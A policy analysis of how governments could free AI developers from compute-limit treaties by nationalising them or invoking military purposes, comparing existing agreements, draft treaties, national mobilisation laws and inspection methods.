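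A government could try to free an AI developer from a rule in two ways. It could redesignate the developer by changing its owner or official standing. Or it could leave the developer's status unchanged and change the declared purpose of its work, as Japan did with whaling and as a state may do with submarine fuel under paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement. The two are easy to confuse because a defence ministry that takes over a developer does both at once, but an agreement can block one and still allow the other.

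### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. On the 25th the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name. In them, the governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither text restricts what anyone may build.

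On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

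The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

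The military understanding Bessent described would be a conduct-based rule if the governments wrote it down. A general could not avoid it by using software from a private company instead of an army laboratory, but he might avoid it by deciding that an operation was not "major", a word that each government could interpret for itself.

A developer's status could matter more for the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

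A reporting law that covers only companies would not apply to an army laboratory. If the government took over a company's laboratory, it would learn of accidents through its own chain of command and could decide in secret whether to warn the other side. Legislators could prevent this by requiring incidents to be reported no matter who runs the system. It is too early to tell which approach either country will choose.

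### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

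The accord depends heavily on who the developer is, because it applies only to companies that signed it. Its methods also rely on a board of directors, which a government department does not have. If the government took over a signatory, the company's promises would probably lapse or become promises the government had made to itself. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory could also stop complying without a takeover.

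### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them a year after opening for signature.

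Article 3 of the convention sets different duties depending on whether a developer is, or works for, a public authority. A party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, it has a looser duty to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose, which it can meet by applying the same obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares which option it has chosen and may change its declaration later.

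Making a private AI developer official therefore has the opposite effect from the one Prussia wanted in 1870. If a government takes over a developer, or hires it to act on the government's behalf, the developer comes under the convention's full set of obligations. A government can do the least under the convention by keeping its developers private and choosing "other appropriate measures".

Changing the declared purpose is far more useful. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The phrase "related to" is loose. If a company trained a general-purpose model that an intelligence agency used alongside thousands of ordinary customers, its government could at least argue that the exclusion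 covered the agency's use.

The convention would do little to limit training even without these exclusions. It mainly concerns AI's effects on people's rights, and it generally does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly as law in the EU's member states. Scholefield and colleagues note that it places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". This brings extra duties, such as testing, but not a ban. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their total measures the size of a training run.

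The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities as well as companies, so a state-owned developer that sells a model in Europe has the same duties as a private one. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption therefore covers targeting software that a private company writes for an army, but not an appointments chatbot that a defence ministry runs for a civilian hospital.

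The Act thus exempts AI systems according to their purpose rather than who owns the developer, and only if that purpose is exclusively military. If a developer sells the same model to an air force and to the public, the Act still covers the public version. To escape the Act completely, the developer would have to give up its civilian customers in Europe, which few large developers could afford.

The limits of the exemption could still be hard to enforce. The same paragraph preserves member states' own powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. A government that says a project concerns national security therefore starts from a strong legal position. A company that trains a model for one army and never markets it may not need the exemption, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers who place such models on the EU market.

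### What the draft treaties would ban

Most proposals for an AI treaty use the amount of computing power, or compute, as a proxy for danger. Three of them write their limits on compute in quite different ways.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) offers a short treaty text with a simple ban. Scholefield and colleagues list provisions for a conditional treaty, under which training above a threshold could continue if it passed safety audits. The longest text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an international agency to control chips, training and some research. It comes from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lead to human extinction.

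| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | Audits above a level that AI safety institutes choose | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model; advance reports above 10²² |
| Whose training it covers | Civilian and military | "Ideally" the private and public sectors | The state's own and that of "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
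| Military exception | None | Ideally none | None |
| Inspection | States report large chip sites and negotiate rules for outside investigators | Routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international body | Continuous checks at declared sites, and challenge inspections with access within 24 hours |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | No terms | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |

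A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both came out in 2025, and neither was the most advanced model of its time.

#### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti requires each state to prohibit "civilian or military" development above the cap, so the prohibition would still apply to a developer taken over by the army. The duty in Article VIII to share evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected violations is easier to escape, because it applies to "civilian artificial intelligence developers." A developer that joined the armed forces would no longer be civilian and would presumably no longer have this duty. The state would still have to report what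 it knew, but other governments would lose a source that did not depend on the state's honesty.

The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train large models with less precise 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. On a literal reading, most of that work would not count towards the cap. The Soviet Union exploited the same kind of gap with its fractional orbital missile. *If Anyone Builds It* avoids the problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher.

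#### The conditional treaty of 2025

Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover models "developed in the private and public sectors for civilian or military use". Covering the public sector would stop a state from exempting a developer by nationalising it, and covering military use would stop a private developer from exempting itself by working for an army. But they propose this coverage only "ideally", perhaps because they expect governments to resist it.

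Their enforcement methods would also weaken if a state took over a developer, even with the full wording. National AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies, would run the most important audits. If they found a model's risks unacceptable, the state would have to pause the model's development. After a takeover, one part of the government would be judging another. The proposal also requires cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. A ministry that trained a model on its own machines would have no cloud company to report it. The proposal could partly make up for this by tracking chip sales, monitoring electricity use and inspecting sites.

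Scholefield and colleagues review several other proposals that would allow some advanced AI development only in an international laboratory. This exception depends on the developer's status, but one government could not exploit it alone, because it would need the other members' agreement to make its own company international. Scholefield and colleagues still reject the exception. They also discuss a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that covers only civilian AI. A developer could escape a treaty with that scope by working for the military.

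#### The superintelligence treaty of 2025

The draft from If Anyone Builds It comes closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each state agrees not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. If a government nationalised a developer, the same training run would fall under the first promise instead of the second.

The draft also restricts arguments about purpose by providing that unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government could not defend a large training run by showing that it only wanted better weather forecasts. It would need an exemption from the new agency's fifteen-member council, and could not issue its own permit as Japan did for whaling. The council could grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote, or ten members, for activities such as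 medical technology or self-driving cars.

A military label could still affect inspections. Article VII requires the agency to vary its checks according to how likely a group of chips is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security, so a defence ministry could argue for lighter checks at its own data centres. The submarine exception has a similar weakness, but the AI agency would have a stronger position than the IAEA because owners would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify.

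The agreement requires states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility. They may not split up, hide or "otherwise reassign" chips to get below that limit. Although the drafters expected more physical kinds of evasion, this wording is broad enough to cover a transfer from a company to the army if the purpose was to avoid declaring the chips.

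Scher and colleagues keep the same training limits in their later version but replace the fifteen-member council with one made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. China would then have to accept any exemption for an American military project, which is hard to imagine. The council approves challenge inspections and takes its proactive decisions by consensus, so a country violating the agreement could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The agreement partly compensates by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify compliance.

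They name secret state-backed projects within member countries as one of the main ways the agreement could fail. Biopreparat was a project of this kind.

Better algorithms also make any compute cap less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same ability from about one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, without breaking the cap or changing its status. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning some AI research and letting officials lower the thresholds quickly.

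### Which escape each text permits

| Text | Can a change of owner release the developer? | Can a change of declared purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Nothing to escape yet | Nothing to escape yet |
| White House accord | Probably, though it has no legal force | No legal duty to escape |
| Council of Europe convention | No, state control brings more duties | Yes, for defence or national security |
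| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| Miotti | No, except from the civilian reporting duty | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not if the public sector stays in | Not if military use stays in |
| If Anyone Builds It | No | Only with a two-thirds vote |
| Scher and colleagues | No | Only with an authorisation that neither the US nor China vetoes |

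None of the binding or proposed limits depends mainly on private ownership, so a state would gain little by making a private developer official, as Prussia planned to do with private ships. The larger weakness is that limits can depend on a system's declared purpose. Both texts that governments have adopted as law exclude defence and national security. The three drafts in the table of terms have no such exception, but the researchers who wrote them did not need any defence ministry's agreement.

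Negotiators would therefore probably try to add a military exception to any real compute cap. If they succeeded, ownership would matter again in practice. A private company that sells chatbots would find it hard to claim that its largest model was for defence. A government could make the claim more believable by putting the company under its defence ministry, even if the work hardly changed. A military exception is not inevitable, since the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for armies as well as everyone else. But many armies had come to see those weapons as having limited value, and governments do not see AI that way.

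### Leaving the agreement instead of evading it

A state that finds a limit intolerable can also withdraw from the treaty, as Japan did from the whaling convention. Finke argues that a treaty should make some allowance for this, because a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. He assumes a compute cap between China and the members of NATO under which no state has the technical means to switch off another's chips, so the parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

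Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so a shorter notice period would let members respond before the outsider had finished. Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. It would also give the remaining members only four months to respond to a state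 that was leaving to train larger models itself.

*If Anyone Builds It*, by contrast, requires a departing state to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even then, other states may sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Withdrawal would therefore be nearly useless to a government that wants to train larger models. Such a government would have more reason to stay in the treaty and hide its project, or to look for a favourable interpretation of the rules. Finke's terms reduce that temptation, but they make it easier for a state to leave and do what the treaty exists to prevent.

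Scholefield and colleagues leave out a withdrawal clause, but this would not let states leave freely. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances may also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions. Finke would omit the clause only if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because states have disputed earlier withdrawals. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

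A fixed term avoids some of these disputes, because the agreement can end without anyone having to justify leaving. But AI developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final years preparing for much larger training runs, and would have strong reasons to persuade their governments not to renew it.

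## How a state could make AI developers and compute providers official, and what others could detect

A future AI treaty might restrict only private developers or exempt military ones. To take advantage of either provision, a government would need the power under its own law to change a company's legal status. The United States and China each have several such powers, ranging from contracting with a company to taking it over completely.

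| Instrument | Who owns the company? | Who decides what it trains? | When is the state responsible abroad? | Kind of redesignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | Its shareholders | The company, within the contract | When it orders or controls the act | Authorisation |
| Compulsory priority order | Its shareholders | The company, but state orders come first | When it orders or controls the act | Closest to authorisation |
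| Military commissions for staff | Its shareholders | The company | When the officer acts on duty | Incorporation of the person only |
| Requisition | Its shareholders, who lose equipment for a time or for good | Whoever the state puts in charge of the equipment | When state personnel run the equipment | Incorporation, if the state runs it |
| Nationalisation | The state | Managers whom the state appoints or keeps | Always for a government body, but not for a separate state-owned corporation | Incorporation, if the company joins a government body |

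### Defence contracts and the dispute over Claude

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two later disagreed about the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

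In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

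In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled against the government on one ground, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on the other ground by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude". It thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department believed the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, answered that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

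These rulings concern the government's power to stop using a supplier. They do not settle whether it can force an unwilling developer to work for it, and blacklisting a company distances that company from the state. But the dispute shows that a contract can give the government little command over a developer. Anthropic decided what Claude would refuse to do, and the department's remedy was to stop using it. A developer in that position would still be private under the 1907 test for converted ships, which requires "direct authority, immediate control".

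### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them before other work. The companies stay privately owned and are paid for the orders. The Act also protects them from damages claims by customers whose orders they delay as a result.

This power is quite well suited to compute providers. An official could order a month's use of 50,000 chips, and the provider would have to move other customers elsewhere. The power is harder to use on developers, because the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it has never sold a model without its usual restrictions. The government might reply that it is ordering the same model and objecting only to the conditions of use.

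The Anthropic dispute nearly tested this. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that the department had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove its safeguards. The department chose the supply chain designation instead, and the two court cases were about that designation. Trump did invoke the Act in June, but to seek voluntary agreements on munitions production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026).

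The government can also use the Act to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025.

A priority order might satisfy a treaty that banned training "without the authority of a state", but it would not satisfy one that banned training by private companies, because a company under such an order is still private.

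### Officers who keep their company jobs

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They serve part-time as advisers and could keep their civilian jobs.

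The army incorporated these men but not their companies, so Bosworth's rank gives it no say in what Meta trains. The American liner *St. Louis* was much closer to a public vessel in 1898, because a naval captain commanded the ship and its civilian crew. A government could copy that arrangement by commissioning a developer's head of training and putting the training under military orders, but nothing suggests that Detachment 201 has this purpose.

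Dual roles also make it harder to determine who is responsible. An executive with a commission might email a team an order to break into a foreign network. The state is responsible if he gave the order as an officer, and probably not if he gave it as a manager, but the email might be evidence for either.

### Mobilisation in China

China's revised National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on 1 October 2026. The adopted text, printed in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), defines mobilisation as converting economic and social strength into defence strength. A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" is enough for mobilisation, even without a war.

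The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilise, and the president then issues the order. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission may act before the Standing Committee decides and report to it as they act.

Even before mobilisation, companies with assigned military research or production tasks must stockpile what those tasks require, including data and software, and hold regular exercises. Once mobilisation begins, anyone supplying these companies with energy, technology, data or software must serve them first, much as under an American priority order. The state compensates companies for direct economic losses from the assigned tasks.

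Article 63 contains the heavier power, which lets governments from county level upwards take civilian resources if stocks cannot meet the need in time after mobilisation. The previous law provided for requisition, in which the state uses property and then returns it. The new law adds expropriation. *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, notes that people generally understand this to mean the owner does not get the property back. The exemptions listed at a local briefing, described in 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), cover household necessities, homes and care institutions, but not data centres.

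Article 8 of China's revised National Defence Mobilisation Law provides for developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview on the Chinese military's website, Professor Xu Kui of the National Defence University counted AI among these fields, and Professor Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said that mobilisation now extends to the scheduling of computing power. Their interpretation is not binding, but a local official would probably read the law the same way.

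The law also widens the pool of people the army can call up. Xu said the pool now includes technical specialists who belong to the militia or have registered for military service, and Li described a shift from choosing reserves by status to choosing them by ability. China could therefore requisition a developer's chips and call up its engineers. The army would then have a working AI laboratory, while the company would still legally exist with the same shareholders.

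Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese mobilisation, concluded from the April draft that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset" (Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*). This fairly describes what the state could do, but the powers to take property and call people up apply only after a decision to mobilise, so it does not mean that Moonshot is already part of the army.

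### Nationalisation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The secretary asked the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Truman had no power to do this without Congress.

A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would face the same obstacle. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and it is doubtful that a training run is either. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the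 owners fairly.

A state can also take ownership or command of a company without taking both. The steel companies' managers kept running the mills after the seizure. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without taking a seat on its board.

State ownership alone does not make a company's acts attributable to the state, according to the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles. A government could therefore buy a developer, keep it as a separate corporation, and say it was no longer "private". If the treaty were badly drafted, its limits would no longer apply, and the government would not automatically be responsible for what the developer did. Drafters could prevent this by providing that any developer a state claims as public counts as a state organ.

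### When one data centre serves many customers

A data centre can serve a ministry, a bank and an AI developer at once, whereas a liner could fly only one flag at a time. A company might rent out 100,000 chips, with 60,000 going to an AI developer, 30,000 to banks and other businesses, and 10,000 to a group of hospitals. A government that wanted to redesignate the largest training job on those chips would have three options.

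- It could take over the whole building. A ban on private companies *hosting* large training runs would no longer apply, but the developer would still be a private tenant, and a ban on private *training* would still cover it. The government would also have to keep the banks and hospitals running.
- It could take over only the 60,000 chips. The dividing line might then exist only in the software that assigns jobs, and an engineer could move it in minutes. Some lines are more solid. Amazon, for example, has run a separate cloud region for US government work since 2011.
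- It could leave the building alone and take over the developer. The training would become official, but the compute provider would remain private. If the treaty also banned private companies from supplying computing power for large runs, the provider would be in breach unless the treaty exempted work for governments.

Treaty drafters could avoid much of this trouble by applying limits to training runs and registering the owner and user of each chip. A register of companies would miss a change that affected only some of a company's machines.

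A data centre's location can also give a state reason to keep foreign inspectors out, even if the centre is entirely private. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. They included Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where the government also does nuclear weapons work and so has strong reasons to close the land to foreign inspectors.

### A 30-day training run under three rules

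Suppose that a treaty bars private training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A company has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100 for this kind of work. Together they reach the limit quickly:

- 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days
- 30 days at this speed gives about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit

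On the morning the run begins, the government takes over the company. The result depends on which rule the treaty contains.

| Rule | Does the 30-day run break it? | What other states gain |
|---|---|---|
| Status-based: no private body may exceed the limit | No, if the takeover is genuine | A government that is responsible for any harm |
| Conduct-based: nobody may exceed the limit | Yes, after 2.9 days | A clear breach by the state |
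| Status-based, and a takeover counts only after 30 days' notice | Yes, after 2.9 days, unless the state gives notice and waits | A month's warning |

Under the status-based rule, the government could also wait until training has started before taking over the company. The company could train privately for two days and reach about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, still under the limit. The government could then take over, finish the run and sell the company back on day 31. The company would own a model trained with ten times the permitted computation, although it had never exceeded the limit while private. The treaty should therefore count all the computation that went into a model, whoever supplied it, and limit what private owners may do with the model afterwards.

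The notice rule would stop this plan but still allow the training. If the government gave notice on the first day, it could start on day 30 and finish on day 60. The company might save about three days by training almost up to the limit while it waited. Other states could use the month to protest, send inspectors or prepare their own response.

Notice is useful only if it comes before the takeover. The 1907 convention set no deadline for listing a converted ship. If an AI treaty gave governments 30 days after a takeover to report it, the report could arrive on the day the model was finished. A larger cluster, with a million chips of the same speed, would pass the limit in about seven hours and finish the run in three days.

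### What other states could see

A state takeover of an AI developer or compute provider is a legal change that leaves no physical trace of its own, since the chips stay in place and draw the same power. Other governments might learn of it from a new law, a company's report to its shareholders or a lawsuit. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public in detail because the company resisted. A developer that agreed to the government's terms would have left much less evidence.

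AI training is easier to detect than a change of status, though still difficult. The most relevant survey of detection methods is Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, revised 2025). They assume that governments will be heavily involved in AI development and that any cheaters will be well-resourced states, so their conclusions still apply after a state takeover.

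Inspectors would start with the chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record them at the factory, follow them to their data centres, count them there and install cameras to check that none left. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart think following chips is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

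Small sites matter under the invented limit because two sites with 5,000 chips each would together reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days if the connection between them didn't slow the work.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. The 100,000 chips and their cooling would draw about 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a data centre answering customers' questions also uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart expect that observers would have difficulty telling from power readings what the chips are doing if a state is trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like.

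Inspectors could instead ask the operator to account for its chips' time. The operator would record every job, and the inspectors would re-run a sample in a data centre both sides trusted. They would then check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden run. In the invented case, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, and the site has 72 million available in 30 days. To rule out such a run, the inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's time.

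Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to work well, and these can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as who really gives the orders. But incorporation makes it riskier for staff to speak. An engineer who might lose her job for talking about a private employer's project may go to prison for it once she becomes an officer.

Most of the technical methods need years of further work. Physical inspection can often substitute for them, so what other states can detect depends heavily on whether inspectors can get into the building.

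### How military secrecy could keep inspectors out

Once a data centre belongs to an army, the government can refuse entry by saying that the chips hold war plans or weapons designs. This claim will sometimes be true, and an outsider cannot easily tell when it is false. Russia's military biological sites stayed closed in the 1990s even after its civilian ones had opened.

Even a small secret area could hide forbidden runs. Suppose the government lets inspectors see 90,000 of the 100,000 chips and keeps 10,000 for classified work. Those 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, slightly more than a run at the limit requires, so the government could carry out one forbidden run every month.

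A state can let outsiders check some things about a facility while keeping the work inside secret. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, where they checked what left without touring the production lines.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could work in a similar way. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, and allow very little data to pass in or out of each group. A group could still run a finished model and send out its answers, which are small. It could not efficiently join a large training run, because chips in such a run exchange enormous amounts of data. At the speed assumed above, 128 chips working alone would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. An army could therefore use AI models in secret on these chips without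 being able to train a very large one on them.

This needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to enter the site to install and monitor the limits. Another proposal puts a tamper-proof processor beside each chip, which could confirm that the chip was doing its declared work without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. A defence ministry would have to trust that the device was not being used to spy on it, and foreign governments would have to trust that the ministry had not altered the device.

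### Applying the Hague conditions to AI

If a treaty let states take over AI developers, it could at least require the takeover to be real. The 1907 conditions for converting merchant ships into warships are a reasonable starting point, along with a rule against converting them back, which the delegates discussed but did not adopt.

| Condition for ships | Possible condition for AI | Main difficulty |
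|---|---|---|
| Direct authority and immediate control | Officials can start, stop and alter training without the company's consent | Officials may lack the knowledge to overrule the engineers |
| External marks of a warship | A shared register identifies the site and its chips | A mark is useful only to someone allowed to look |
| A commissioned commander | The state appoints and can dismiss the head of training | The state may simply appoint the existing manager |
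| A crew under military discipline | Staff are under military or civil service rules | The same rules discourage whistleblowers |
| Observance of the laws of war | The public project keeps the safety rules that bind private ones | If these include the compute limit, there is no escape left |
| Entry in the list of warships | The state notifies other parties before training | Governments may want to hide the project |
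| No changing back during the war | Models trained under state control stay there | Models are easy to copy |

The condition on control is probably the most useful. It would exclude Anthropic's contract, Detachment 201 and the US government's stake in Intel. It might also have excluded the steel mills seized in 1952, where the companies' presidents remained in charge.

The comparison with converted ships is weakened by the fact that an AI developer needs no official recognition to train a model, whereas a raider had to be recognized as a warship to stop neutral vessels lawfully. The developer's government may also prefer that the project go unnoticed. An AI treaty would have to give states a reason to register their projects, for instance by treating any unregistered project as private and therefore illegal.

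A ban on changing back to private status would also have to work differently for AI. A navy could remove the guns from a liner before returning it to its owners, but a trained model keeps its abilities, and an employee who leaves for a private company takes their know-how with them. The ban would have to apply to the model and every copy of it rather than to the company. It would also need to last longer than a wartime rule, because an AI race may have no clear end.

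Even perfect conditions would satisfy only some purposes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare several possible futures, including one in which the US government runs a national AI project and one in which private companies continue with little regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under the private companies. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both, and think the national project makes war more likely. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. But if they are roughly right, a treaty against private training could protect people from criminals with powerful models while encouraging the race between states that its drafters feared.

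### Whether states would limit their own military AI

One objection to a conduct-based rule is that major powers may refuse to sign it unless it exempts their own armies, so a rule on private developers is the best that negotiators can get.

States have sometimes given up weapons they valued. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles because each cared more about removing the other's than about keeping its own. Likewise, a military exception in an AI treaty would free a country's rivals from the limits as well as its own army. But training runs are harder to count than missiles, and even the missile treaty broke down. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

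Under a limit on training, armies could still use existing models and train smaller ones for navigation, logistics or analyzing photographs. This argument is less persuasive to a general who believes that the largest models will bring the greatest advantage.

The case for exempting the army depends on what governments think the danger is. If they mainly fear that terrorists or criminals will misuse a powerful model, it makes sense to restrict private companies and exempt the army. If they fear that nobody can control such a model, the exemption is useless to them, because the model is no safer when the army runs it. Governments that hold the first view will probably insist on the right to redesignate private companies as official, and better drafting will not change their minds.

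Negotiators could then try for a narrower exception, in which each state would declare a small number of military projects, give notice before every run and accept a higher ceiling, perhaps 10²⁶ operations. This would be better than an unlimited exception, but inspectors would have to check the ceiling as carefully as they would have checked a ban. The invented company would reach 10²⁶ operations after 29 days, and inspectors would have to confirm that the run had stopped.
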